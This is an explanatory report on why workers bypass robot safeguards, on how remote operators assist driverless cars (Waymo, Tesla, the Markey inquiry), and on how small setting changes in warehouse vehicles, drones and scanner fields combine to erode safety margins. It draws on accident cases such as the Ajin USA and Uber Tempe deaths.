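Suppose a robot jams 12 times per shift and each safe shutdown and restart takes 3 minutes. Using the gate properly then takes 36 minutes per shift, which a worker with a production target will notice. A better gripper that reduced the jams to two per shift would lower this to 6 minutes, as would cutting each shutdown and restart to 30 seconds. Neither change would help a worker who needs to see why the boxes keep jamming. Without a window to look through, that worker may still bypass the gate switch with a spare actuator.

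The guide for manufacturers puts the remedies in a similar order. Designers should first remove the incentive, then make bypassing harder, and where appropriate have the control system detect it. In the example, a gate switch that signals "closed" throughout a shift with 12 jams would be suspicious. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* calls machines assessed as having a high incentive for bypassing unsafe and says that companies must not operate them. In the survey, 12.2% of respondents considered bypassing tolerable in exceptional circumstances, and others would accept it with alternative protection based on a risk assessment. According to DGUV, almost all the answers that tolerated bypassing came from people whose work has no explicit link to occupational safety. A company that permits such exceptions needs a register of them, so that a temporary bypass does not stay in place.

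In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), safety practitioners at four companies tried out an extended version of the method. This version lists 72 possible incentives for bypassing, including workers' beliefs and managers' behaviour, and rates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high. The probability was high for programming a robot by moving it through its task and for clearing jams on a discharge conveyor. For the jams, the practitioners identified reasons such as a poor view, repeated reaching into the danger zone and the wish to remove fallen products without stopping production.

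The incentive to bypass the same enclosure around the same conveyor was rated only moderate for weekly cleaning and preventive maintenance. This supports the method's premise that the incentive depends on the task as well as the safeguard. A company that gives each safeguard a single score could therefore miss the tasks where the incentive is higher.

The results depend on who fills in the table. The researchers found that safety practitioners working alone tend to be subjective because they don't operate the machines, and they recommended including operators. Their questionnaire asked the practitioners whether the ratings seemed accurate, which is a weaker test than checking whether workers bypass the safeguards with high ratings. The companies also volunteered, and a firm whose managers prefer not to know about bypasses would probably get less honest answers.

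### Deaths and injuries involving robots

Many robot-related deaths occur during the kinds of tasks that tempt people to bypass safeguards. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then checked each match by hand. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them, and in 32 of the 41, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the person.

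Someone was maintaining the robot in at least 24 of the 41 cases. The type of maintenance is recorded for 17 of those 24, and 12 of the 17 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The German respondents most often associated bypassing with much the same work. Layne also recounts earlier investigations, including one of a worker who was crushed when a laser-guided forklift restarted while he was removing debris from it, a job very similar to that of the technician who pulls plastic wrap off a warehouse vehicle.

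The study cannot show how many of these people had bypassed a safeguard, because Layne did not code for it and only about a quarter of the descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain. A worker may have entered through a gate with a disabled interlock, skipped the shutdown procedure, or worked on a robot that had no adequate guard. Layne also thinks the search missed some deaths, because its terms did not include words such as "manipulator", and treats the maintenance figures as minimums. Maintenance appears in 8 of the 19 cases up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 later ones, but the later descriptions are more detailed, so the increase may not be real.

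Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved only medical treatment or at most seven days off work. The annual number of claims fell by 51% over the period. About three quarters of the claims involved robot arms that share a workspace with people, where there may be no gate to bypass. Suresh and colleagues recorded whether the robot was in a cage and whether it had power, but not whether someone had disabled a safeguard.

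Researchers cannot calculate how much bypassing adds to the risk unless accident reports say what state the safeguards were in. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues examined severe injuries that employers had reported to OSHA and called for more structured and detailed descriptions.

### The death of Regina Elsea

One death is documented much more fully, mainly in *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a 2023 decision by a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission. Regina Elsea, aged 20, had operated machines for about three months at Ajin USA, a car parts manufacturer in Cusseta, Alabama. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine inside a robot cell. Two supervisors and several other employees went in to find the problem, and Elsea joined them. A robot suddenly started and crushed her against another machine, and she died the next day.

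Ajin had a written lockout procedure for cutting off a machine's energy and preventing anyone from restoring it while people are working. Employees had to switch the robots to manual mode and open the gate at the back of the cell, where an interlock disabled the robots. Each person then had to hang a personal lock on the gate so that nobody could close it. On the day of the accident, none of them hung a lock. A supervisor later conceded that a single lock on the open gate would have kept the robot from moving.

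The violations were for skipping lockout, not for tampering with an interlock, so an inspector looking for spare actuators and taped switches could have found nothing wrong with the cell. The motive was probably similar to the one for bypassing safeguards, though. A former operator testified that changing a robot's welding tips took three to four minutes with lockout and one to two minutes without. Another said she changed tips four or five times a day. If both were typical, skipping lockout saved an operator roughly 10 minutes a day.

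A security camera recorded the cells for about 70 minutes, including the accident. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, workers entered cells without lockout at least five times in the last 15 minutes, in front of supervisors who did nothing. The judge was struck by how normal this looked, since nobody hesitated or checked whether a supervisor was watching.

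Some managers had raised the problem in writing. In October 2014, the general manager for human resources warned colleagues by email that employees were skipping or bypassing lockout and that some managers condoned it. The safety manager complained again in November 2015 and in May 2016, about six weeks before Elsea's death. An OSHA inspector had toured the plant in March 2016 and seen no lockout violations. Two former operators testified that staff had known about the visit, and one remembered everybody scrambling to find their protective equipment.

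Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating the lockout standard and had to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, and $1 million to Elsea's estate. In a separate case, OSHA cited the company for 51 violations. A judge upheld most of them, and OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) puts the penalties at more than $1.3 million.

The outcome for individual violations depended heavily on the evidence. Besides Elsea's own entries, OSHA cited 12 cases of workers or supervisors entering cells without lockout on 17 and 18 June. The camera captured five of them, and Ajin did not deny that they happened. The other seven relied on workers' accounts. The judge upheld three of these because two former operators testified in court, and dismissed the other four because one worker had not signed the relevant part of his statement and another did not appear at the trial.

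## What do remote operators do for driverless cars, and what can outsiders see of it?

Remote operators respond to requests for guidance from driverless cars that encounter something unusual, such as traffic cones in an odd pattern. At Tesla they can also drive a stuck car at low speed. Companies authorise this work and say they log it, which distinguishes it from the skipped lockouts and spare gate actuators found in factories. But outsiders see little of the record. They learn about individual interventions mainly from crash reports and official investigations, and none of the seven companies that a US senator questioned in 2026 would disclose how often its staff step in.

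Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent each company 14 questions about its remote staff in February 2026. Much of the public detail about their work comes from the companies' replies, which describe procedures that outsiders have few ways to check.

### From a question to a manoeuvre

In remote assistance, where the distant person only advises, the vehicle normally starts the exchange. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its specialists respond to requests from a truck, for example at an unusual road closure. Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company, has published more detail. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and Waymo's letter to Markey, a request goes roughly as follows:

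1. The car's software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It may do so even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free agent with a certificate for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path.
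5. The software compares the advice with the car's current surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a general pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Remote agents answer a car's request within seconds on average, and the car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime. Waymo wrote that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. If a car still cannot continue, roadside staff retrieve it.

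A car may reject a suggestion when something is in the way. In a video that Waymo cited to Markey, a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in its path. It moved once the road was clear.

The other companies divide the work a little differently. Motional's car stops and sends a proposed plan, which an agent can approve or replace. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, so a single click may lift a limit that engineers set. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet but give guidance only on request, while Waymo's agents do not watch cars between requests. An agent who waits for requests can help only with problems that the software has detected, because a car that misreads a scene with full confidence will not request help.

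Agents also act after crashes. When a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

### The school bus in Austin

The clearest public view of a single exchange comes from an incident that hurt nobody. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out to halt traffic. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped.

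According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approaching the bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had gone by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

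The car stopped correctly, then left after the agent gave it a wrong answer. This does not yet establish that the answer alone caused the violation. When NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March, it had not determined a probable cause. It did not explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or how much weight the software gave the reply.

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. One case cannot show how often such a check fails, but it does suggest where the check is weak. Software can reject a proposed path if the car's own sensors detect a cyclist there. It has much less evidence for rejecting a person's answer when it asked because it could not classify what it saw. Waymo promised Markey, more specifically, that the car is designed to refuse unsafe *path* suggestions. A "No"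 about a bus's lights is not a path suggestion, and driving past the bus in a clear lane may have passed a check that searches for obstacles.

The office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local licences, but this agent worked in Michigan. The usual delay between a car and Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, far too short to matter here because the bus had its stop arms out throughout the exchange. The connection could still have been unusually bad that morning.

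Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In December 2025, Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The car on East Oltorf Street used the same generation of the driving system. A software update may change when a car sends a question to a remote operator, but it cannot ensure that the operator interprets the picture correctly.

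Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported that the NTSB had since added another illegal pass, on 25 March, to the same investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may well not appear before 2027.

Outsiders know about the exchange largely because the bus had cameras, including some on its stop arms, and the school district reported what was happening. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but there was no crash. On a street without those cameras, the only record of the wrong answer might have been in Waymo's log, where an auditor would have had to select that session and notice the mistake.

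### When the remote operator drives

Tesla gives its remote staff more power. In its reply to Markey, Tesla wrote that they can advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short distance, alter its destination and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can drive it remotely (teleoperation). They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph, though a later passage in the letter requires the car to be stationary when they take over. Tesla's reason for allowing this is that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

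Waymo does not use teleoperation, but it has built a similar capability for one situation. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three crashes that happened while Tesla operators were controlling the cars remotely. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek reports that someone was injured but not admitted to hospital.

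In January 2026, another monitor in Austin wanted help with navigation. According to Tesla's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the operator took over the stopped car, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front-left fender and tyre. The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when an operator was getting a car out of a dead-end road. The car entered a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing only property damage.

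Both Austin crashes happened below the 10 mph limit, which reduces the damage an operator can do but does not prevent collisions. The limit is also much higher than Waymo's. A car at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 2 mph, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

For months, the public could not tell that a remote operator had been driving in either Austin crash, because Tesla had the narratives in its crash reports to NHTSA withheld as confidential business information. According to Electrek, it was the only operator of automated cars to withhold every narrative. Outsiders could still count crashes, and in February Fortune (2026) calculated that Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles, or about once every 57,000 miles. That rate does not distinguish between software errors, other drivers' mistakes and remote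 operators' mistakes. The remote operators' role in the two crashes became public in May 2026, when Tesla lifted the redactions on all 17 of its narratives.

Markey had asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had caused or contributed to. Tesla replied on 26 March, after both Austin crashes but before it released the narratives, and left that question out. It wrote that some answers would reveal trade secrets. But the narratives mostly helped Tesla once released, because they showed that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes.

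Even the unredacted data are easy to misread. NHTSA's form has a field for the type of driver or operator, and of its 22 reports, Tesla entered a remote operator only in the one on the Houston crash. A researcher who filtered by that field would miss two of the three crashes, which can be identified only from the narratives.

Electrek also points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is bound to be true because crash reports contain only crashes. Three crashes would be alarming in 100 sessions of remote driving and much less so in 100,000, and Tesla does not disclose the number of sessions. The number of crashes may also have grown. In November 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's latest crash reports. That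 count may include the three crashes above.

### What seven companies would not disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on 31 March 2026, draws on the seven replies and follow-up correspondence. Its main finding is that every company refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the operator, but Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for it.

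| Company | One-way latency | Answer on how often staff intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | The frequency varies |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | Confidential, and not comparable between companies |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | No total, only the changing share of one type of request |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Withheld details for security, privacy and commercial reasons |
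| Tesla | Not given | Omitted, with a general reference to trade secrets |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | Trade secret, and not material to performance |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Not addressed in its letter |

The companies' reasons for withholding the frequency are partly valid. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests would mislead, because its cars resolve most of them alone and may send one when they don't strictly need help. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, and that figure would not count requests that had no effect. May Mobility objected that companies do not measure sessions in a standard way. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between companies, but each company could still publish its own figure with a definition so that readers could follow it over time.

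Motional has disclosed useful information about its remote interactions without giving a total. About 90% of them concerned unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, but only about 6% did by March 2026, which the company credits to better lane changing and avoidance. The drop indicates what the software has learned to handle, but outsiders can't tell from it whether Motional's cars need less help overall, because a share can fall while the total rises.

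Markey's office treats the spread in latency as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous level for remote assistance. Another tenth of a second hardly affects an agent who takes several seconds to study a scene, and the companies designed their cars to stop or pull over if the connection fails. Delay directly affects someone steering, because at 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, before the operator has seen the obstacle. Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets staff drive, and one of the two that did not report their latency.

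The companies seem to keep detailed internal records. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the assistance software and links each session to that person. May Mobility adds every proposal to the vehicle's log and records its agents' screens. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week. Waymo had an outside certification company, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and checked its practices against guidance from an industry consortium. Waymo has not published how many wrong answers its own audits find, a figure of particular interest after the Austin case.

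The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and was preparing a bill to regulate where remote staff work, their qualifications, latency and reporting.

### A rough limit from Waymo's staffing

Waymo keeps the frequency secret, but outsiders can roughly estimate it from the company's staffing. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which each week drives over four million miles and provides over 400,000 rides. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

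Suppose each session occupies one agent for one minute. If all 70 agents worked without a pause, they could handle 70 × 60 = 4,200 sessions an hour, or at most 1.4 per hour for each of 3,000 vehicles. The weekly maximum would be about 705,600 sessions, or roughly 1.8 per ride and one every 5.7 miles.

The true rate is probably well below this, since agents take breaks and wait for requests, and some of the 70 spend their time on collisions, police and towing. But the limit depends on three assumptions:

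- **One minute per session.** This is a guess. Waymo wrote that an exchange typically lasts only seconds, and with 15-second sessions the limit rises to 5.6 per vehicle-hour.
- **All 3,000 vehicles on the road.** If half of them are parked or charging, the limit for a car in service doubles to 2.8 an hour.
- **Only sessions that take up an agent's time.** Cars may send many more requests, because their software settles most of them before anyone answers.

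This limit is loose enough to fit both a car that needs help on almost every ride and one that needs it once a month. It rules out only that a person guides each car most of the time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the agents as overseeing some 3,000 robotaxis. That averages about 43 cars per agent, though no agent watches a particular group of cars.

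The figures are also out of date. Waymo served six US cities in February. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 cities, and that the cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. Repeating the calculation would require new numbers for both the agents and the fleet.

### When hundreds of cars need an answer at once

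An average rate also doesn't show when many cars need help at once for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that they may proceed, then wait for the reply.

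This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their normal level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for confirmation, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park its cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met California's definition of a stop in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest, at most about 64. First responders moved two cars by hand. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary traffic queues, and that a car may not have needed the help it received.

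If all 829 cars had sent a one-minute request at the same moment, and 70 agents had handled only those requests, the last car in the queue would have waited about 12 minutes. It might then have sent another request at the next dark junction. Hundreds of waiting cars can block the streets that fire engines need.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there account for it and send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also means more cars will cross dark junctions without a person's confirmation, relying more on software that Waymo says can recognise dark signals "in most contexts".

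At a conference with the regulator on 9 January, Waymo claimed confidentiality for its data on stops. Three weeks later it voluntarily released these figures for this one event, but reserved the right to keep the same kind of data in its quarterly reports confidential.

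## How do small adjustments change a robot system over time?

Small adjustments tend to remove a problem that staff notice every day and add a risk that they seldom notice. Several together can use up a safety margin that each alone would leave intact. A changed setting stays in effect, whereas a remote operator's answer affects only one car at one junction.

### One change to a threshold

By lowering the vehicle's sensitivity, the technician in the warehouse raised the threshold at which it stops. Suppose the navigation software gives the space ahead a detection score and stops the vehicle if the score exceeds the threshold. Dust, glare and reflections make the scores vary. They follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for clear space or 3 for an obstacle.

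A threshold of 1.5 is halfway between the two means, so the software wrongly stops for 6.7% of clear spaces and misses 6.7% of obstacles. A threshold of 2.0 is two standard deviations above the mean for clear space but only one below the mean for obstacles. False stops fall to 2.3% and misses rise to 15.9%. If the vehicle passes 2,000 clear spaces and 10 obstacles a day, the daily numbers are as follows:

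| Threshold | False stops per day | Missed obstacles per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 134 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 46 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 3.1 |

The first increase avoids about 96 false stops for each additional miss, but a second increase of the same size avoids only about 22. A technician pleased with the first change has an obvious reason to try another, although the trade-off is more than four times worse.

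Staff notice the gain by midday, because every false stop leaves a vehicle standing in an aisle until someone deals with it, and there are now 88 fewer a day. They often have no way to notice a miss, because a person steps out of the way, or the protective field stops the vehicle and the log records an ordinary stop.

Suppose one miss in 100 ends with the vehicle touching something. Contact then happens about once every 150 days at the old threshold and about once every 63 days at the new one. The first month after the change still has a 62% chance of passing without contact. When contact does happen, nobody can tell from that one case whether the new threshold was responsible, because contacts also happened before the change.

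Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, and some obstacles are harder to detect than others. If a low pallet fork scores only 2 on average, the software misses it 31% of the time at the old threshold and 50% of the time at the new one. A technician who tests the change by standing in front of the vehicle would not find out how often the software misses the fork.

### The test car in Tempe

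Engineers at Uber faced a similar choice about false alarms, with cars that drove on public roads at much higher speeds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its automated test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline based on the car's recordings.

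The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second.

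Uber had programmed this delay, which it called "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the crash within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

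When the delay began, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, so the delay alone did not cause it. But Uber had also decided that the software should not brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Because of the two rules together, the car did not brake hard in the last second before impact.

Uber may have had a safety reason for wanting fewer sudden stops. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. If needless braking contributed to any of those 25, reducing it would have protected people too.

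The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's set-up disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, ran a test on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

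Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October, the company gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, who now used a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change placed more demands on the remaining operator and removed a layer of protection.

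The delay, the disabled brakes and the single operator all made safety depend on one person's attention. That person, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

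The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors originally charged her with negligent homicide, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports. The plea agreement reduces the offence to a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

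Uber, rather than one person improvising, decided to delay braking, disable the Volvo system and use a single operator, and it could give reasons for each decision. But it had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or corporate safety plan, so it had nowhere to assess the decisions together. The crash is therefore better evidence of how decisions combine than of gradual drift. Only the move to one operator changed an existing practice, while the other two decisions were part of how Uber had designed the test car.

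Uber resumed testing nine months later. By then it had moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system had priority, removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an impact and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests the original obstacles could be overcome. However, Uber was now driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before, and false alarms may be easier to avoid at that speed.

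### Settings that are safe one at a time

Researchers can't repeat the Tempe crash with different combinations of safeguards, but they can fly a simulated drone thousands of times with different settings. Most of this work uses ArduPilot and PX4, open-source programs that fly many of the world's drones. Each has hundreds of parameters. The documentation recommends a range for each parameter, so a user might reasonably assume that a drone is safe if every value is within its range.

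Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) showed in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* that this assumption is wrong. They selected 20 ArduPilot parameters that affect how the drone tilts and turns, and trained a neural network on logs of stable simulated flights to predict the drone's next state. A search program then repeatedly changed the settings, kept those with the largest predicted deviations, and passed the worst ones to a flight simulator.

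The search flagged 2,319 combinations of permitted values, and 2,036 of them proved unsafe in simulation. In 968 cases the motors were at risk of producing too little thrust. The drone strayed from its path in 500 cases and crashed in only two. The researchers also confirmed 106 unsafe combinations on real drones.

ArduPilot's checks prevent takeoff with a further 564 of the unsafe combinations. However, the program accepts these same settings if the user enters them during flight, when they are at least as dangerous.

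Narrower ranges exclude more unsafe combinations but leave users less freedom to adapt the drone to different missions. With one narrow set, Han and colleagues kept 28 of the combinations they had tested, and only one was unsafe. A wider set kept 236, of which 133 were unsafe.

The reason combinations matter is easiest to see in the controller that keeps a drone steady. It has three adjustable values, or gains. The proportional gain, *k*ₚ, sets how strongly the drone reacts to its current error, such as being a metre off course. The integral gain, *k*ᵢ, responds to error that has built up over time, and the derivative gain, *k*_d, responds to how quickly the error is changing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, start from a standard condition for stability. If *k*ᵢ, *k*ₚ + *a*₁ and *k*_d + *a*₂ are all positive, a simplified system is stable when

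(*k*ₚ + *a*₁)(*k*_d + *a*₂) > *k*ᵢ

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are constants that depend on the drone. Suppose that both constants are 1, *k*ₚ and *k*_d are also 1, and *k*ᵢ is 2. The left side is 2 × 2 = 4, so the drone is stable. One technician raises *k*ᵢ to 3 because the wind keeps pushing the drone off course. It remains stable, since 4 is greater than 3. If another technician had instead lowered *k*_d to 0.4 to make the drone less sensitive to vibration, the left side would be 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, still above the original 2. But with both changes, 2.8 is less than 3, and the drone is unstable.

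A real drone's limits are less regular than in this formula because of sensor noise and differences between flight modes, so Wang and colleagues used the formula as a starting point and searched for the actual boundary in simulation. In 48 hours, their method found an average of 3,853 unsafe settings per flight mode, compared with 449 for an earlier tool. The limits also varied by mode. They found 36,584 unsafe settings in ArduPilot's Brake mode, which brings the drone to a halt, and 20,477 in Circle mode. A new value that tests safe in one mode may therefore be unsafe in another.

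The effect of an intervention can also depend on its timing. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, simulated an operator taking over a drone during an automatic take-off. They ran 20 tests for each of three ranges of delay. The takeover failed in every test within the first second, in 65% of tests between one and five seconds, and in none between five and ten seconds. In the middle range, all the failures occurred while the autopilot was still in one of its own modes, before the mission software took control. An operator who had practised only late takeovers would have good reason to expect earlier ones to work too.

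A correct adjustment can also reach only part of the software. In an invented example, a drone's home position is 100 metres above sea level and its next waypoint is 30 metres above home, so it flies to 130 metres. The operator then corrects the home altitude to 110 metres. The autopilot software, PX4, keeps flying the drone to 130 metres, but its arrival check now uses 140 metres, so the drone never registers that it has arrived and circles indefinitely. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this flaw and reports 105 previously unknown ones in PX4 and ArduPilot. The researchers used AI agents to propose possible flaws from code extracts, test them in a simulator and check the flight logs, then verified the results by hand.

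Ground robots have similar problems. Many run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework for assembling robot software from ready-made components. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) analysed 228 questions from a developers' forum and identified 50 types of misconfiguration. Existing detection methods did not cover 27 of them. In one case, a developer typed "imu_data" instead of "imu/data", and the component waited for motion-sensor readings that never came. Such errors often produce no useful warning. The sample leaves out any misconfiguration that nobody noticed or asked about.

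Software can now make some of these adjustments itself. Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RisConFix*, had language models retune a simulated ArduPilot drone during flight whenever it became unstable. The DeepSeek model repaired 97% of the 1,421 risky starting configurations and Qwen repaired 82%, with up to five attempts per flight. But success meant only that the drone became stable on that mission. The published algorithm records each flight's original settings, problems, outcome and number of repairs, but not the new settings. If an operator kept a repaired configuration for later missions, that record alone would not show which settings the drone was using.

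These counts show that some combinations of settings within the permitted ranges are unsafe. They do not measure how often staff end up with those combinations, because the researchers were searching for failures and the totals depend partly on how finely they divided each range. Estimating the frequency would require records of the settings people use in the field.

### How acceptable changes use up a margin

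The same thing can happen to the distance between a person and a dangerous machine. Suppose a robot arm works without a fence, and a laser scanner monitors the floor around it. If someone enters the scanner's field, the arm has to stop before that person can reach it, so the field must extend far enough to allow for the person's walking speed and the arm's stopping time.

The standard for this calculation is ISO 13855, of which ISO (2024) published a third edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a German maker of safety equipment, gives the new formula:

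S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the required distance, K is the person's speed and T is the total time from detection until the machine has stopped. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the edge of the field, and Z covers supplements that depend on the application. DGUV confirms a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s. According to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, the new edition uses flat-rate values when a person approaches parallel to the field, as on a floor. The example below uses 850 mm for D_DS, about an arm's length, and zero for Z. A real installation needs the values from the current standard, which may be larger.

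If the arm takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the required distance is 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 mm. The installer sets the field to 1,900 mm, which leaves 250 mm to spare. Over the following year, three people each change something:

- A fitter installs a heavier gripper, and the arm now takes 0.1 seconds longer to stop.
- A technician adds a 0.1-second filter so that the scanner ignores brief signals from dust.
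- A shift leader has 150 mm trimmed from the field because passing pallet trucks keep stopping the arm.

| Changes in force | Distance needed | Field installed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,650 mm | 1,900 mm | 250 mm |
| Heavier gripper only | 1,810 mm | 1,900 mm | 90 mm |
| Filter only | 1,810 mm | 1,900 mm | 90 mm |
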